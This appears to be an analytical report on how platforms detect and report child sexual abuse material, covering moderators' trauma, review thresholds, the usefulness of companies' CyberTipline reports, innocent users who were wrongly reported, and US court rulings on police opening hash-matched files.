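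There is modest evidence that counselling helps. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had less secondary trauma but no less general distress, and 40% of those surveyed thought the service had improved their mental health. Among the American investigators, those with access to a mental health professional had slightly fewer trauma symptoms, but the link disappeared once Mitchell and colleagues accounted for other working conditions. Investigators still had fewer symptoms if they worked at an agency with a general wellness programme, had more control over their work or learned how cases ended. A reviewer at a company may never hear what happened to a report, and passing on some results would take little effort.

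*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs who took part in its resilience training. On a scale from 10 to 50, average secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months of the job and 21.2 after about a year. Burnout rose slightly. The researchers, who all work for TaskUs, conclude that participants were not at significant risk of increased distress during the study.

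The study had no comparison group that went without the training, so nobody can tell whether the training helped. Only 131 people took the third and last survey, and they had started out with less traumatic stress than the others, averaging 20.2 compared with about 21.8. Some of the others had joined too late to take a third survey, but some may have left because of the work.

#### Tricks for keeping images out of the mind

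Some psychologists think a visual task such as Tetris can stop a disturbing image from becoming a lasting memory, and *AURA* (2024) lists it among the measures researchers have studied for content workers. *Evidence that Tetris Reduces Immediate but Not Subsequent Daily Intrusions* (Wessel, Krans and colleagues, 2025) reports a replication across several laboratories in which volunteers watched a distressing film. Playing Tetris reduced intrusive memories immediately afterwards but not in the following days, when a reviewer would most need relief.

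Two simpler ideas have done no better. Websites advise people to imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. *No evidence of protection* (2026) tested this on 202 people in a simulated moderation task and found that it didn't reduce harm. Cook and Cai (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, showed more than 300 experienced moderators baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks from judging 200 invented posts. The accumulated strain of the job seems to have cancelled out most of any benefit, and people who had been moderators longer felt worse.

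#### Showing people fewer images

The surest way to limit exposure is to show reviewers only the images they need to see. One organisation that Rottier and colleagues describe receives batches of up to 2 million files and uses hashes to remove everything it has already verified before people start reviewing. A company can do the same with images its own reviewers have already judged. If its flags contained as many duplicates as CyberTipline reports, where fewer than half of the images are unique, deciding once per image would more than halve the number of images its reviewers open. It would also make decisions consistent, but a wrong decision would apply to every copy, so images with many copies deserve a second review.

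Reporting hash matches unopened, as some companies do, spares reviewers even more, but then nobody checks for bad list entries.

A second model that pre-sorts flagged images mainly removes innocent ones. Experts at the organisations that Rottier and colleagues studied disagreed about how far to trust such software. Some would let it replace one of the human reviews, others would only use it to order the queue, and none of the organisations would let it decide alone that an image was illegal.

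### How thresholds and double review set each person's exposure

Measures that save reviewers' time can leave fewer people to view the same amount of abuse material. The next table shows how many CSAM images each reviewer on the example service would see in a shift if the company employed only enough reviewers to open every flagged image.

| Setting | Reviewers | One review | Two reviews | Three reviews |
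|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 10,000 wrong flags a day | 21 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 60% recall, 1,000 wrong flags | 3 | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| 80% recall, with a second model that leaves 500 wrong flags | 2 | 11 | 22 | 33 |

With a second model, the company needs two reviewers instead of 21, but each sees about ten times as much CSAM, or 33 images a shift. That is still far below what many police investigators see, though reviewers at a larger service with many hash matches to check could come much closer.

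The company could share those two reviewing jobs among ten people who spend most of their time on other work. If each image is reviewed once, each person would see about two CSAM images a day instead of 11. But more people would be exposed, and some who would otherwise never have seen such material might develop symptoms. The studies conflict on whether the amount of exposure matters, so we can't tell from them which arrangement does less harm overall. People who volunteer for the work, and can leave it without losing pay, are at least better placed to judge how it affects them.

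Requiring three reviews for every image nearly triples how often someone has to look at an abuse image. Rottier and colleagues suggest two reviews for clear cases and a third when a reviewer is unsure, keeping blind triple review for material that may become evidence in a criminal case. If about 8% of images needed a third opinion, as in the Dutch test, third reviews at the example service would add roughly two viewings of CSAM a day at the looser threshold instead of 22. Two reviewers who confidently make the same mistake would not ask for a third opinion, so the company should also send a small random sample of clear cases to a third reviewer.

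## Sending reports that police can use

With two reviews for each confirmed image, the example service finds about 22 CSAM images a day. It must report them to the CyberTipline, but US law lets the company decide most of what a report contains. An investigator can do very little with an obviously illegal picture if the report gives no clue to who uploaded it or where.

### What a useful report contains

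NCMEC says that a report police can act on usually includes details of the user, the imagery and a possible location for the child or the offender. The location often comes from the internet address the uploader used. An internet provider may be able to look up which customer had that address at a given moment, so the report also needs the exact time.

Small omissions can make this lookup fail. Many customers of a mobile network may share one address, so the provider may also need a port number to help single out one connection. Meta (2026) wrote in a letter to the US senator Chuck Grassley that it began adding port numbers in January 2025. It has also put the timestamps in all its reports into a single time zone. Even a complete report doesn't help if the provider has already deleted its records. DW reported in July 2026 that the German government was pushing for a law allowing internet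 addresses to be kept for three months.

Reports about conversations need more context, because investigators may have to show that one person was a child and that the other knew it. Meta uses software to spot users who claim to be adults but are probably minors. Police told the company that its reports didn't explain why the software had flagged a user, so they didn't have enough information to get a judge's permission to request account records. Meta now explains how the software works and includes at least 30 messages from the conversation.

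### Correct detections that lead nowhere

In 2025, more than 10% of companies' reports had too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened. About half of those came from one Amazon account. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, a summary of what NCMEC told the senator, lists some of the worst reporters:

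| Company | Reports in 2025 | Share with a usable location |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | 0% |
| Grindr | 111,000 | 4% |
| Box | 1,131 | 12% |
| Streamable | 1,596 | 39% |
| Zoom | 768 | 45% |

Grindr, a dating app, included some location information in 35% of its reports in 2024. In 2025, even among the reports it marked as high priority, 93% had no location, according to The Washington Times (2026).

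Sometimes a company has the missing information but doesn't send it. More than 90% of the reports from the AI company xAI were originally unusable because they contained too little information about the user. After NCMEC raised the problem with X Corp., the company behind the social network X, xAI resubmitted all its past reports with more user details, including locations.

A report can also be complete but give police no new information. When thousands of people share the same abuse video as a sick joke, every detection is correct, but police may have identified the child years ago.

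A report about a hijacked account may lead police to its innocent owner. Some pictures that break US law are legal where the uploader lives, so police there have no crime to investigate.

### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Of these, 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services, an account Amazon created to report what it found when scanning data for AI projects, so the increase doesn't show a comparable rise in AI-generated abuse material. Amazon's reports contained no file or web address that would have let anyone find the picture, and no information about a suspect.

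Amazon (2026) told Grassley in April that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 detections it had reported and confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM. The other 99.60% were false positives, and Amazon withdrew those reports. At 500 images a shift, one person would have needed about 2,200 shifts to review every detection.

Amazon had chosen to accept many false alarms. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. Amazon also says it was looking for known CSAM, which suggests it was matching hashes. If so, hash matching with a loose enough threshold can be as imprecise as a poor classifier.

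The 99.60% is the share of flags that were wrong, so precision was 0.4%, close to the 0.24% on the example service. The false positive rate was far lower. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon wrote only that it scanned "billions" of items. If it scanned 2 billion, it wrongly flagged about 0.055% of the innocent ones, and about 2.2 items per million were confirmed CSAM. If it scanned 10 billion, the false positive rate was about 0.011%, and only 0.4 items per million were confirmed CSAM. In both cases, the false positive rate seems low, but almost all flags were wrong because CSAM was so rare.

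By contrast, Amazon Photos, which stores customers' pictures, has people verify hash matches. It reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025. By August 2026, Amazon had also started having people review anything it found on the public web before reporting it.

#### The AI checkbox

The AI-related total was misleading partly because the reporting form has only one "Generative AI" checkbox. A company might tick it for a newly generated image, an old photograph found in training data, or a user's written request for abuse material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* argues that the form needs to change, as well as the way Amazon fills it in.

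NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the rest of the reports. About 182,000 concerned users who had made, altered or possessed AI-generated abuse material, or had tried to, and 12,000 concerned material in training data. Another 133,000 contained no explanation of how anyone had used AI.

Companies also fail to label many AI-generated files when they report them. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while companies had labelled only about 11,000. An investigator who relied on the companies' labels could spend weeks looking for a child who doesn't exist.

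### What German and Danish police did with their reports

In Germany, reports from NCMEC go to the federal police, the BKA. Its staff check whether each report describes a crime, look for leads, identify the local force responsible and pass the report on. According to a graphic on the BKA's findings, the number of reports rose from 55,635 in 2020 to 205,728 in 2024.

Only 106,353 of the 2024 reports were relevant under German criminal law, according to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a press release from the interior ministry (BMI), the BKA and the government's abuse commissioner (UBSKM). The other 99,375, or 48%, were not. Checking those for ten minutes each would keep about ten people busy full time.

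The share has hardly changed since. Meister (2026) reported in June, in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day, about half of them not criminally relevant. Meister and a member of the German parliament call these "Falschmeldungen", or false reports. Some surely are, but others may contain pictures that are illegal in the US and legal in Germany.

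Danish police opened 2,097 cases in 2024, against 10,918 reports. The European Commission's figures for earlier years show how the two numbers have moved apart:

| Year | Reports to Denmark | Cases opened | Cases per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7,556 | 2,474 | 33 |
| 2023 | 9,938 | 2,278 | 23 |
| 2024 | 10,918 | 2,097 | 19 |

Reports rose by 44% in two years while cases fell by 15%. The figures don't show whether this happened because the reports became less useful, because more of them concerned the same people, or because the police had no time for more cases.

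Sweden's experience suggests that police may lack the time to investigate every report. In 2023, Swedish police ran a national operation to work through NCMEC reports that nobody had prioritised, some of them from 2018. Swedish authorities also point out that one case may cover several reports about the same user, so a low number of cases doesn't mean that police ignored the other reports.

#### Why these are not false positive rates

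Suppose a detector scans 10 million images, flags 100 and makes no mistakes. The company reports all 100 to the police, who set aside 30 that give no location, 25 copies of one viral picture, 15 about people they are already investigating and 10 in which no local law was broken. They open cases from the other 20, so 80% of the reports lead to no new case even though the detector's false positive rate is zero.

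The published figures measure different things:

| Source of the reports | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, 2025 | 0.4% of 1,098,047 | Detections that Amazon's reviewers confirmed as CSAM |
| NCMEC reports to Germany, 2024 | 52% of 205,728 | Reports relevant under German criminal law |
| NCMEC reports to Denmark, 2024 | 19 per 100 of 10,918 | Cases that Danish police opened |

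Amazon's figure is a precision, because people checked whether each flagged item was CSAM. The German figure reflects legal judgements about reports that cover other kinds of suspected abuse as well as images. The Danish figure depends on how police count cases and how many cases they can take on. Calculating a false positive rate from any of these figures would require the number of innocent images the companies scanned, which neither police force has.

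### Meta's reports in a New Mexico courtroom

Meta sent nearly 11 million reports to the CyberTipline in 2025, more than half of the total. New Mexico sued the company in 2023, and the quality of these reports became an issue at the trial in early 2026.

Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, testified that she wrote to Meta in 2023 to say its reports lacked credibility with police. She said Meta repeatedly sent the same viral memes, as well as reports on hacked accounts that identified only the original owner (Hughes, 2026, *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*). About two thirds of the US task forces on internet crimes against children had declined Meta's tips because their quality was so poor at the time.

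On cross-examination, McNulty said that NCMEC had seen improvement over the past two years or so, but that earlier improvements had taken an extremely long time. The two-thirds figure therefore describes a low point, not Meta's reports today. It also doesn't show how many of the rejected tips were wrong, because a task force that refuses a whole stream of reports also refuses the good ones.

New Mexico officials called many of Meta's tips "trash". *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal reporting law for the company sometimes sending too many potentially useless tips. This is a fair explanation for tips about viral abuse videos shared as memes, since each share is still an apparent crime. But the law doesn't stop a company from saying that an account was probably hacked,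 or from adding a location it already has.

Some of the trouble arose after the reports left Meta. The company agreed with NCMEC to label unwanted sexual messages without aggravating factors separately, so that these lower-priority reports would not go straight to the task forces. Meta says that a coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway, and that fixing it in 2026 cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching task forces by about 45%. Both organisations have reputations to protect, NCMEC in its criticisms and Meta in its defence, but they agree that investigators received many reports they couldn't use.

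### Why companies report too much

Under US law, a company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report CSAM, and up to $1 million after that. No similar fine applies to an honest report that turns out to be wrong, and the law largely protects companies from lawsuits over their reports.

A company that considers only its own costs when setting a reporting threshold can send police many wrong reports. Suppose a wrong report costs the company $1 in staff time, and it expects failing to report CSAM to cost $1,000 in fines and bad publicity. Under the cost-weighted rule for thresholds, it will report anything with odds above 1 to 1,000 of being CSAM. If police spend ten minutes on each report, they would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to find one correct report among those closest to the threshold. The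 company would set a higher threshold if it had to pay for that time.

A platform employee told researchers in an interview that "All companies are reporting everything to NCMEC for fear of missing something." Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who worked on the interviews, quotes this in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*. But companies may fear the law more than they need to. The fines are for knowing and wilful failures to report, so a company shouldn't be fined because a reviewer honestly mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult.

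Companies also send reports that the law doesn't require. According to NCMEC, TikTok routinely sent content featuring adults or clothed children, and Discord sent pictures of adults and of violence that had nothing to do with child abuse. When NCMEC complained, TikTok reportedly replied that it had higher priorities and couldn't say when it would fix the problem. Large totals may even help a company's image, since NCMEC says many companies boast about how many reports they send.

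#### Fines for incomplete reports

The STOP CSAM Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make more of the report's contents compulsory. A company that knowingly left out reasonably available information, or knowingly sent false information, could face a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000. That would give companies a reason to include a location they already have.

Pfefferkorn worries most about the bill's requirement that companies state whether software created or altered an image. The wording is so broad that it seems to cover a photograph someone has brightened. Companies would probably mark more images as created or altered by software to be safe, and the label would be less useful to police. Reviewers would also have to study very disturbing pictures for longer to decide whether they were real. A mistake in either direction could be serious. For example, police may give a real child's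 case low priority if a company reports the picture as AI-generated.

A narrower rule might avoid most of this. It could require companies to send the account details, times and internet addresses they already hold, which can be collected without anyone looking at the image, and make judgements about the image optional.

### Sorting and bundling

NCMEC has to find the urgent reports among more than 21 million a year. In 2025 it escalated about 53,000 reports, or about one in 400, that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. Its staff label files with the child's estimated age and features such as violence, which helps police decide what to open first.

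Even after this sorting, there were about 1.9 million reports in 2025 that each concerned a particular US state. If the 61 task forces shared them equally, each would receive about 85 reports a day.

Bundling, which groups copies of a viral picture into one report, reduces the number of reports without discarding evidence. Meta now does this and says it contributed significantly to the fall in CyberTipline reports in 2024. NCMEC had attributed part of that fall to encryption. Both could be right, but only encryption would mean that companies were finding less abuse. Anyone who uses yearly totals to judge how much abuse is happening would have to separate the two effects.

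Discord is combining its reports into 12-hour batches, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*. If one user uploads 40 abuse images in an afternoon, an investigator is better off with one report than with 40. But urgent reports need to skip the batch, because a message suggesting that someone is on the way to meet a child can't wait 12 hours.

Bundling can also hide an abuser. If 5,000 people share a viral video, one of them may be abusing a child, as in Google's case of the single known file. A company could check which of the 5,000 have other flags on their accounts and report those people separately.

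#### Did reporting improve in 2026?

Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026, and in August NCMEC told him that all eight had significantly improved their reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* lists the changes. TikTok greatly reduced its irrelevant reports, and Grindr sent about 7,000 old reports again with better location data and promised to do the same for another 54,000.

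The summary describes what the companies changed but doesn't give the share of their reports that police can now use. Senators publicising their own inquiry also have a reason to present it as a success. The share of reports with a usable location would be a simple test of the changes, because NCMEC already calculates it for individual companies.

Police feedback would be a better measure of a report's usefulness if enough police gave it. NCMEC says that police found over 80% of Snapchat's reports unusable, but this figure covers only the reports they gave feedback on. An investigator may be more likely to write back about a useless report than a good one, or may write back only after an arrest. Asking police about a random sample of each company's reports would give a fairer figure and show companies which missing details matter most.

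### What happens to people who are wrongly reported

Amazon's million false reports probably harmed nobody directly, because they didn't identify anyone. If they had come from customers' accounts, at the Amazon Photos average of about seven images per account, they would have implicated more than 150,000 people.

On the example service, about one innocent image a day still gets reported after two reviews if the reviewers make mistakes independently. If each image belongs to a different person, the company wrongly reports about 365 people a year. That number rises to about 18,000 if the reviewers make the same mistakes on hard cases, as in the earlier example.

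#### Two fathers and their doctors

The best-known cases are from 2021. The New York Times reported in August 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google disabled his account two days after he took them. He lost his email, his contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, which Google also provided. He appealed and explained that the pictures were for a medical appointment, but Google refused to restore the account.

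Google had also reported him. San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in the account, including his searches, messages and location history, and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator had tried to reach him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. The father sent Google the police report, but the company still wouldn't give the account back. A father in Houston had almost the same experience after a doctor asked for pictures of his son, and police there cleared him too.

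This mistake would be hard to prevent with a better detector alone, because the pictures did show a child's genitals and neither the software nor Google's reviewers had information about the appointment. Contacting the user before reporting might have cleared it up, but it would also give an actual abuser a chance to destroy evidence. Google could more easily correct the mistake afterwards, by treating a police finding that no crime occurred as strong grounds for restoring the account.

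#### More recent cases

In July 2025 the BBC reported on three men whom Meta had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and banned from Instagram. Meta restored their accounts after the BBC contacted its press office. More than 100 other people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them. Nobody verified all of those claims, and complaints sent to a broadcaster don't show how often such mistakes happen. But the three confirmed cases suggest that ordinary appeals may leave a mistaken ban in place until a journalist contacts Meta.

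Mark Russo, an app developer, lost his Google account in 2025 after uploading the NudeNet collection to test a nudity detector. The technology site 404 Media reported that December that Russo hadn't known the collection contained abuse material, and that he had alerted child protection organisations once he found out. Google's software had correctly identified the images as abuse material, but the company later said its review should have recognised the upload as non-malicious, and restored the account.

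Police make such mistakes as well. Meister notes that the BKA itself has sent out false reports of alleged child pornography.

#### Appealing and clearing one's name

A user who appeals to the company may get the account back, although few do, and appeal figures are a poor measure of how many people were innocent. The user could then go to court, but the European Commission has found no instance of a user in the EU suing a company over a decision of this kind. Suing a company the size of Google over a lost email account is expensive, and it attaches the user's name to an accusation of child abuse.

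A user may also learn of an investigation too late to recover the pictures that could prove them innocent. Most of the companies in the European Commission's report keep detected material for no more than 12 months, and in 2024 Meta kept data on appeals for 195 days. The father in San Francisco learned about the police investigation roughly ten months after he took the photographs, and someone who found out a little later might find that the company had already deleted theirs.

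Restoring a user's account doesn't withdraw the report. By then NCMEC may have passed it to a police force, possibly in another country, where it could sit in a queue for years, as some reports did in Sweden. Amazon has withdrawn reports in bulk after finding that they were wrong. Companies could also withdraw a report whenever they reverse a decision about one person, and ask NCMEC to tell every police force that received it.

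## Turning a flag into evidence

A flag can be good enough for a company to report and still be of little use in court. In the US, the standard of proof rises from the report to the search of a suspect's account or home, and again at trial.

### Reporting, searching and convicting

A company must report an "apparent violation" of the child exploitation laws, but Congress never defined "apparent". In *United States v. Lowers*, a federal appeals court whose area includes Virginia and North Carolina took the word to cover pictures that look like CSAM but may turn out not to be (Thacker, 2026). A company can therefore report an image it has real doubts about.

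To search someone's account or home, police normally need a warrant, and a judge should issue one only if there is probable cause, which the Supreme Court describes as a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. The Court has refused to put a percentage on it. At trial, prosecutors have to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. For possession, they broadly have to prove that the picture is illegal, that it shows someone under 18, and that the defendant knowingly had it.

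| | For a report | For a warrant | For a conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash match | Enough, if the list is sound | Usually strong evidence | Connects the file to a known image, but not to a person |
| Classifier score | A reason for someone to look | Depends on precision on that service | Adds little, since jurors can see the image |
| Reviewer's confirmation | Enough | Strong, especially with a description | Jurors still decide for themselves |

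Google's reviewers confirmed 99.5% of its hash matches in the EU in 2024, well above the fair probability needed for probable cause. On the example service, only 0.24% of the classifier's flags are right, which falls far short of that standard. One reviewer's confirmation raises the probability that a flag is right to about 19%, and a second raises it to 96% if the two reviewers make independent mistakes. For new material, probable cause therefore comes mostly from the reviewers' confirmations.

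### What police may look at without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and courts can exclude evidence that police obtain by violating it. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so Google may scan its users' files. A constitutional question arises when a police officer opens one of those files.

Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they need a warrant to go further. The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder inside a tube, put everything back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent took the bags out and tested the powder, which was cocaine. The Supreme Court allowed the agent to reopen the parcel because there was a "virtual certainty" that it held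 nothing significant beyond what the employees had described. The test went beyond the employees' search, but the Court allowed it because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

Four years earlier, in *Walter v. United States*, the Court had ruled against the FBI. A company received boxes of obscene films by mistake. Its employees read the explicit labels and held a film up to the light, but couldn't make out the pictures. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant, which went further than the employees had gone.

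*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) applied these rules to a hash match. AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email, and AOL sent the email with all four images to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the email and every attachment. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, held that NCMEC counted as part of the government or as its agent, and that the analyst had examined more than AOL had. The email and the other three attachments could have contained legal, private material. The result didn't depend on the reliability of hashing, and the court left open whether the analyst could have opened the matched image alone.

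### Six appeals courts, evenly divided

Six federal appeals courts have decided whether police may open a hash-matched file that nobody at the company has opened, and they are split three to three. Each court sets the law for the federal courts in a group of states.

The Fifth Circuit ruled first, in *United States v. Reddick* (2018). PhotoDNA had flagged files that a Texas man uploaded to Microsoft's cloud storage, and a detective opened them without a warrant. The court compared the detective's search to the cocaine test, because opening the files merely confirmed what the match had already indicated.

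In *United States v. Miller* (2020), which concerned files in a Gmail account, the Sixth Circuit rejected that comparison because looking at a picture reveals much more than a yes-or-no answer. The court still ruled for the police because a Google employee had once viewed a file with the same hash, so the detective was virtually certain to see a picture that the employee had already seen.

In *United States v. Wilson*, Berzon (2021) wrote the first appeals ruling the other way, for the Ninth Circuit. Google had matched four email attachments and reported them as "A1", an industry code for a sex act involving a child who has not reached puberty. An agent in San Diego opened the attachments, then used detailed descriptions of them to get a warrant for the account. Berzon compared the code to the film labels in *Walter* because it gave only the general type of picture. By opening the files,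 the agent learned who was in each picture, what they were doing and whether it met the legal definition.

Berzon also relied on the rule that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. The Google employee had looked at a file in a stranger's account. Wilson could not have objected to that, so it could not have ended Wilson's own right to privacy either. A California state court had approved the search of the same four pictures a year earlier, so the law on opening a matched file can differ even within one state.

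Raggi (2024) followed this reasoning for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher*. Google had matched a single image, and an investigator with the New York State Police opened it without a warrant. Google's software had established only that two 32-character strings were the same. Thacker took the same position for the Fourth Circuit in March 2026.

Four months later, Newsom (2026), writing for the Eleventh Circuit in *United States v. Brillhart*, left the circuits evenly divided. In his view, police exceed a private search when they open files the company never examined, but not when they look more closely at a file it did examine. He reasoned that the software had only saved a second employee from repeating the first one's work.

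Pan (2026), writing for the court in Washington, D.C., in *United States v. Johnson*, declined to choose a side. Google had sent 19 automatic reports on about 220 videos, and a detective opened three or four of the videos before asking about a warrant.

| Court and case | Warrant needed? | Reliability of the match | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, *Reddick* | No | Near-perfect | Allowed |
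| Sixth Circuit, *Miller* | No | Near-perfect; the defendant had not challenged it | Allowed |
| Ninth Circuit, *Wilson* | Yes | Prosecutors had not proved exact copies | Excluded |
| Second Circuit, *Maher* | Yes | No evidence offered, and it would not have mattered | Allowed |
| Fourth Circuit, *Lowers* | Yes | No evidence offered, though prosecutors had to prove it | Allowed |
| Eleventh Circuit, *Brillhart* | No | Near-perfect, according to witnesses | Allowed |
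| D.C. Circuit, *Johnson* | Left open | Matches might not be exact | Allowed |

### What is virtually certain after a match?

Courts that trust hash matching have cited very small probabilities of error. Newsom collects several examples. A guide for judges puts the chance that two different data sets share a hash at less than one in a billion, and the *Miller* court took another figure, 1 in 9,223,372,036,854,775,808, from a state manual. Newsom also cites a court that accepted an error rate of one in 50 billion.

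These figures describe different technologies. The second is 2⁶³, which doesn't fit MD5's roughly 1 in 10³⁸ chance that two unrelated files match. One in 50 billion is the poorly documented estimate for PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash. The *Reddick* court likewise described hash values as specific to a particular image's data, which is true of MD5 but only loosely true of PhotoDNA.

None of the numbers measures how often a matched file turns out not to be CSAM, which would be more useful to know. Google's reviewers rejected about one in 183 of its hash matches in the EU in 2024. That rejection rate is far higher than one in nine quintillion, but it is still a very good record and ample for a warrant. Whether it amounts to virtual certainty is debatable.

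Some of the rejected matches may have been correct matches to a badly labelled image. Thacker makes this point and cites *United States v. Holmes* (2024), in which Facebook reported a hash match that didn't meet the federal definition of CSAM. A perfect matching algorithm would not have prevented that report. An FBI agent opened the two reported pictures without a warrant, and the Ninth Circuit found that this violated the Fourth Amendment.

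The courts also had different evidence about Google's software. In *Maher* and *Lowers*, Google employees stated that it finds "exact or very similar" images. In *Brillhart*, an e-crimes investigator testified that two files with the same hash are the same file, and nobody contradicted her. The file seems to have had an MD5 hash, so she was probably right about that file. Prosecutors could settle this part of the dispute by finding out which kind of hash produced the match and asking the company how often its reviewers reject such matches.

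Better evidence would not settle the whole dispute. Raggi wrote that even proof of identical images would not have changed the result, because the investigator still learned what the picture showed. Newsom replied that a hash "is the content" of a file in another form, not a label on it. That goes too far, because an MD5 hash has 128 bits however large the picture is, and nobody can reconstruct the picture from it. Someone who still had the original could use the hash to show what a matching file contains. But Google apparently keeps only the hashes, so it could not have shown police what its employee once saw.

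Newsom argues more convincingly that *Jacobsen* never required a detailed description. The FedEx employees in that case told the agent little more than that they had found white powder. If a private search only has to establish that something is probably illegal, an exact match to a carefully reviewed image does that at least as well as a glance into a parcel.

### Why the evidence usually survives

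Of the four appeals courts that found or assumed an illegal search in these hash-match cases, only the Ninth Circuit excluded the evidence. Courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and they make exceptions when exclusion would deter little.

Under the good-faith exception, a court can admit evidence if the police reasonably believed their search was lawful. When the New York investigator opened Maher's file in 2020, *Reddick* was the only appeals ruling on the question, and it allowed such searches. Raggi therefore upheld the conviction, which rested on about 4,000 images and five videos that police found later. In *Wilson*, the trial judge had said the exception would not apply, and prosecutors didn't contest this on appeal. The Ninth Circuit overturned the conviction, which carried an 11-year sentence.

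In *Lowers*, Thacker held that excluding the evidence made no sense because too much had happened in the long gap between the illegal search and the evidence's discovery. A detective in Virginia opened at least three unviewed files in May 2020. Police later searched a family's home and found nothing, but the father mentioned that his adult son had moved to North Carolina. The son agreed to a search of his phone, which led to the discovery of CSAM in his apartment that December.

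In *Johnson*, a prosecutor told the detective to apply for a warrant. The magistrate judge agreed that there was probable cause but refused to sign because he thought no warrant was necessary. Pan held that the detective could rely on the magistrate judge's advice, even if it was wrong.

The good-faith exception weakens as courts settle the law. An officer in New York who opens an unviewed match without a warrant can no longer point to a lack of rulings against doing so. The San Diego task force had begun getting warrants for unviewed files by the time of the *Wilson* appeal.

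Prosecutors have also argued that users give up their privacy when they accept terms that let a company look for illegal content. Judge Randolph, who agreed with Pan about the outcome in *Johnson*, would have decided the case on that ground. Thacker compares a Google account to a hotel room, which housekeeping may enter but police may not. In *Maher*, Google told users in its terms that it "may" review content and asked them not to assume that it does. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy goes further than either judge, arguing that a private contract can never define someone's rights against the government.

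### Classifier flags that nobody has viewed

These rulings suggest that police would nearly always need a warrant to open an image flagged by a classifier that looks for new material, though none of them concerns such a classifier. Nobody at the company would have seen the image, whereas with a hash match somebody has at least seen a copy of the matched picture.

The closest case is *Johnson*, which involved Google's video software. The software flags a file if any part of it matches a known video, even a slightly altered one. Pan knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search, and a classifier's flag is weaker evidence than an inexact match. Even Newsom, who approved the hash match, left open whether a private search needs human involvement, and noted that a person had reviewed the original.

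Raggi mentions an earlier case, *United States v. Wilbert* (2020), in which a chat service's software flagged images by shapes, colours and other features. The court ruled that an officer could view one image without a warrant because an employee had already looked at it, but not another that the employee hadn't reviewed. The ruling isn't binding on later cases, but it fits the reasoning in *Maher*.

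Randolph suggests that a court could treat Google's matching software like a drug-sniffing dog, which the Supreme Court allows police to use without a warrant because the dog's alert reveals only whether drugs are present. The comparison might also fit a classifier's score, but an officer who opens the file sees whatever is in it, and nearly all the files flagged on the example service are innocent.

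The comparison with dogs could also mislead a judge about probable cause. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can justify a search if the dog has done well in controlled tests, and gave little weight to its record in the field. Applying that reasoning to a classifier would repeat the mistake of judging its precision on a test set. If half the images in a test were CSAM, about 99.9% of the example classifier's flags would be correct, compared with 0.24% on the service itself.

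A warrant application that relies on a classifier should give the classifier's precision on images uploaded to the company's own service with scores similar to the flagged image's. In *Wilson*, the agent's application didn't explain how Google screened images, and Berzon agreed with the trial judge that the application would have failed without its descriptions of the pictures. More information about the screening might have been enough to support the warrant without them.

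### A minute of review or a warrant

If someone at the company opens a file before reporting it, police can look at the same file without a warrant, even in the three circuits that require one for unviewed matches. Reporting matches unopened spares the company's reviewers from having to see the images, but police may then need a warrant.

Suppose the example service reports its 19 daily hash matches without opening them, one per report, for a total of 6,935 reports a year. If 9% concern users in the US, as for the CyberTipline as a whole, about 620 go to American police. A little over a third of Americans live in the three circuits that require a warrant, so police there would need about 230 warrants a year. If each warrant takes two hours, that is 460 hours of work. A reviewer who spent one minute on each match could check all 6,935 in 116 hours.

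Police would not always need so many warrants. The detective in *Johnson* sought one for all 19 reports. State courts may also follow different rules from the federal courts in their area. The calculation also omits the effect on a reviewer who opens every match and has to look at 19 more abuse images a day.

A company can reduce the harm by having someone open only a few files from each report. In *Lowers*, Google's reviewers had viewed 31 of the 156 files, and its report identified which ones. NCMEC's employee opened only those 31. The detective opened at least three of the other 125, though opening only the 31 would have given her plenty of evidence for a warrant to open the rest.

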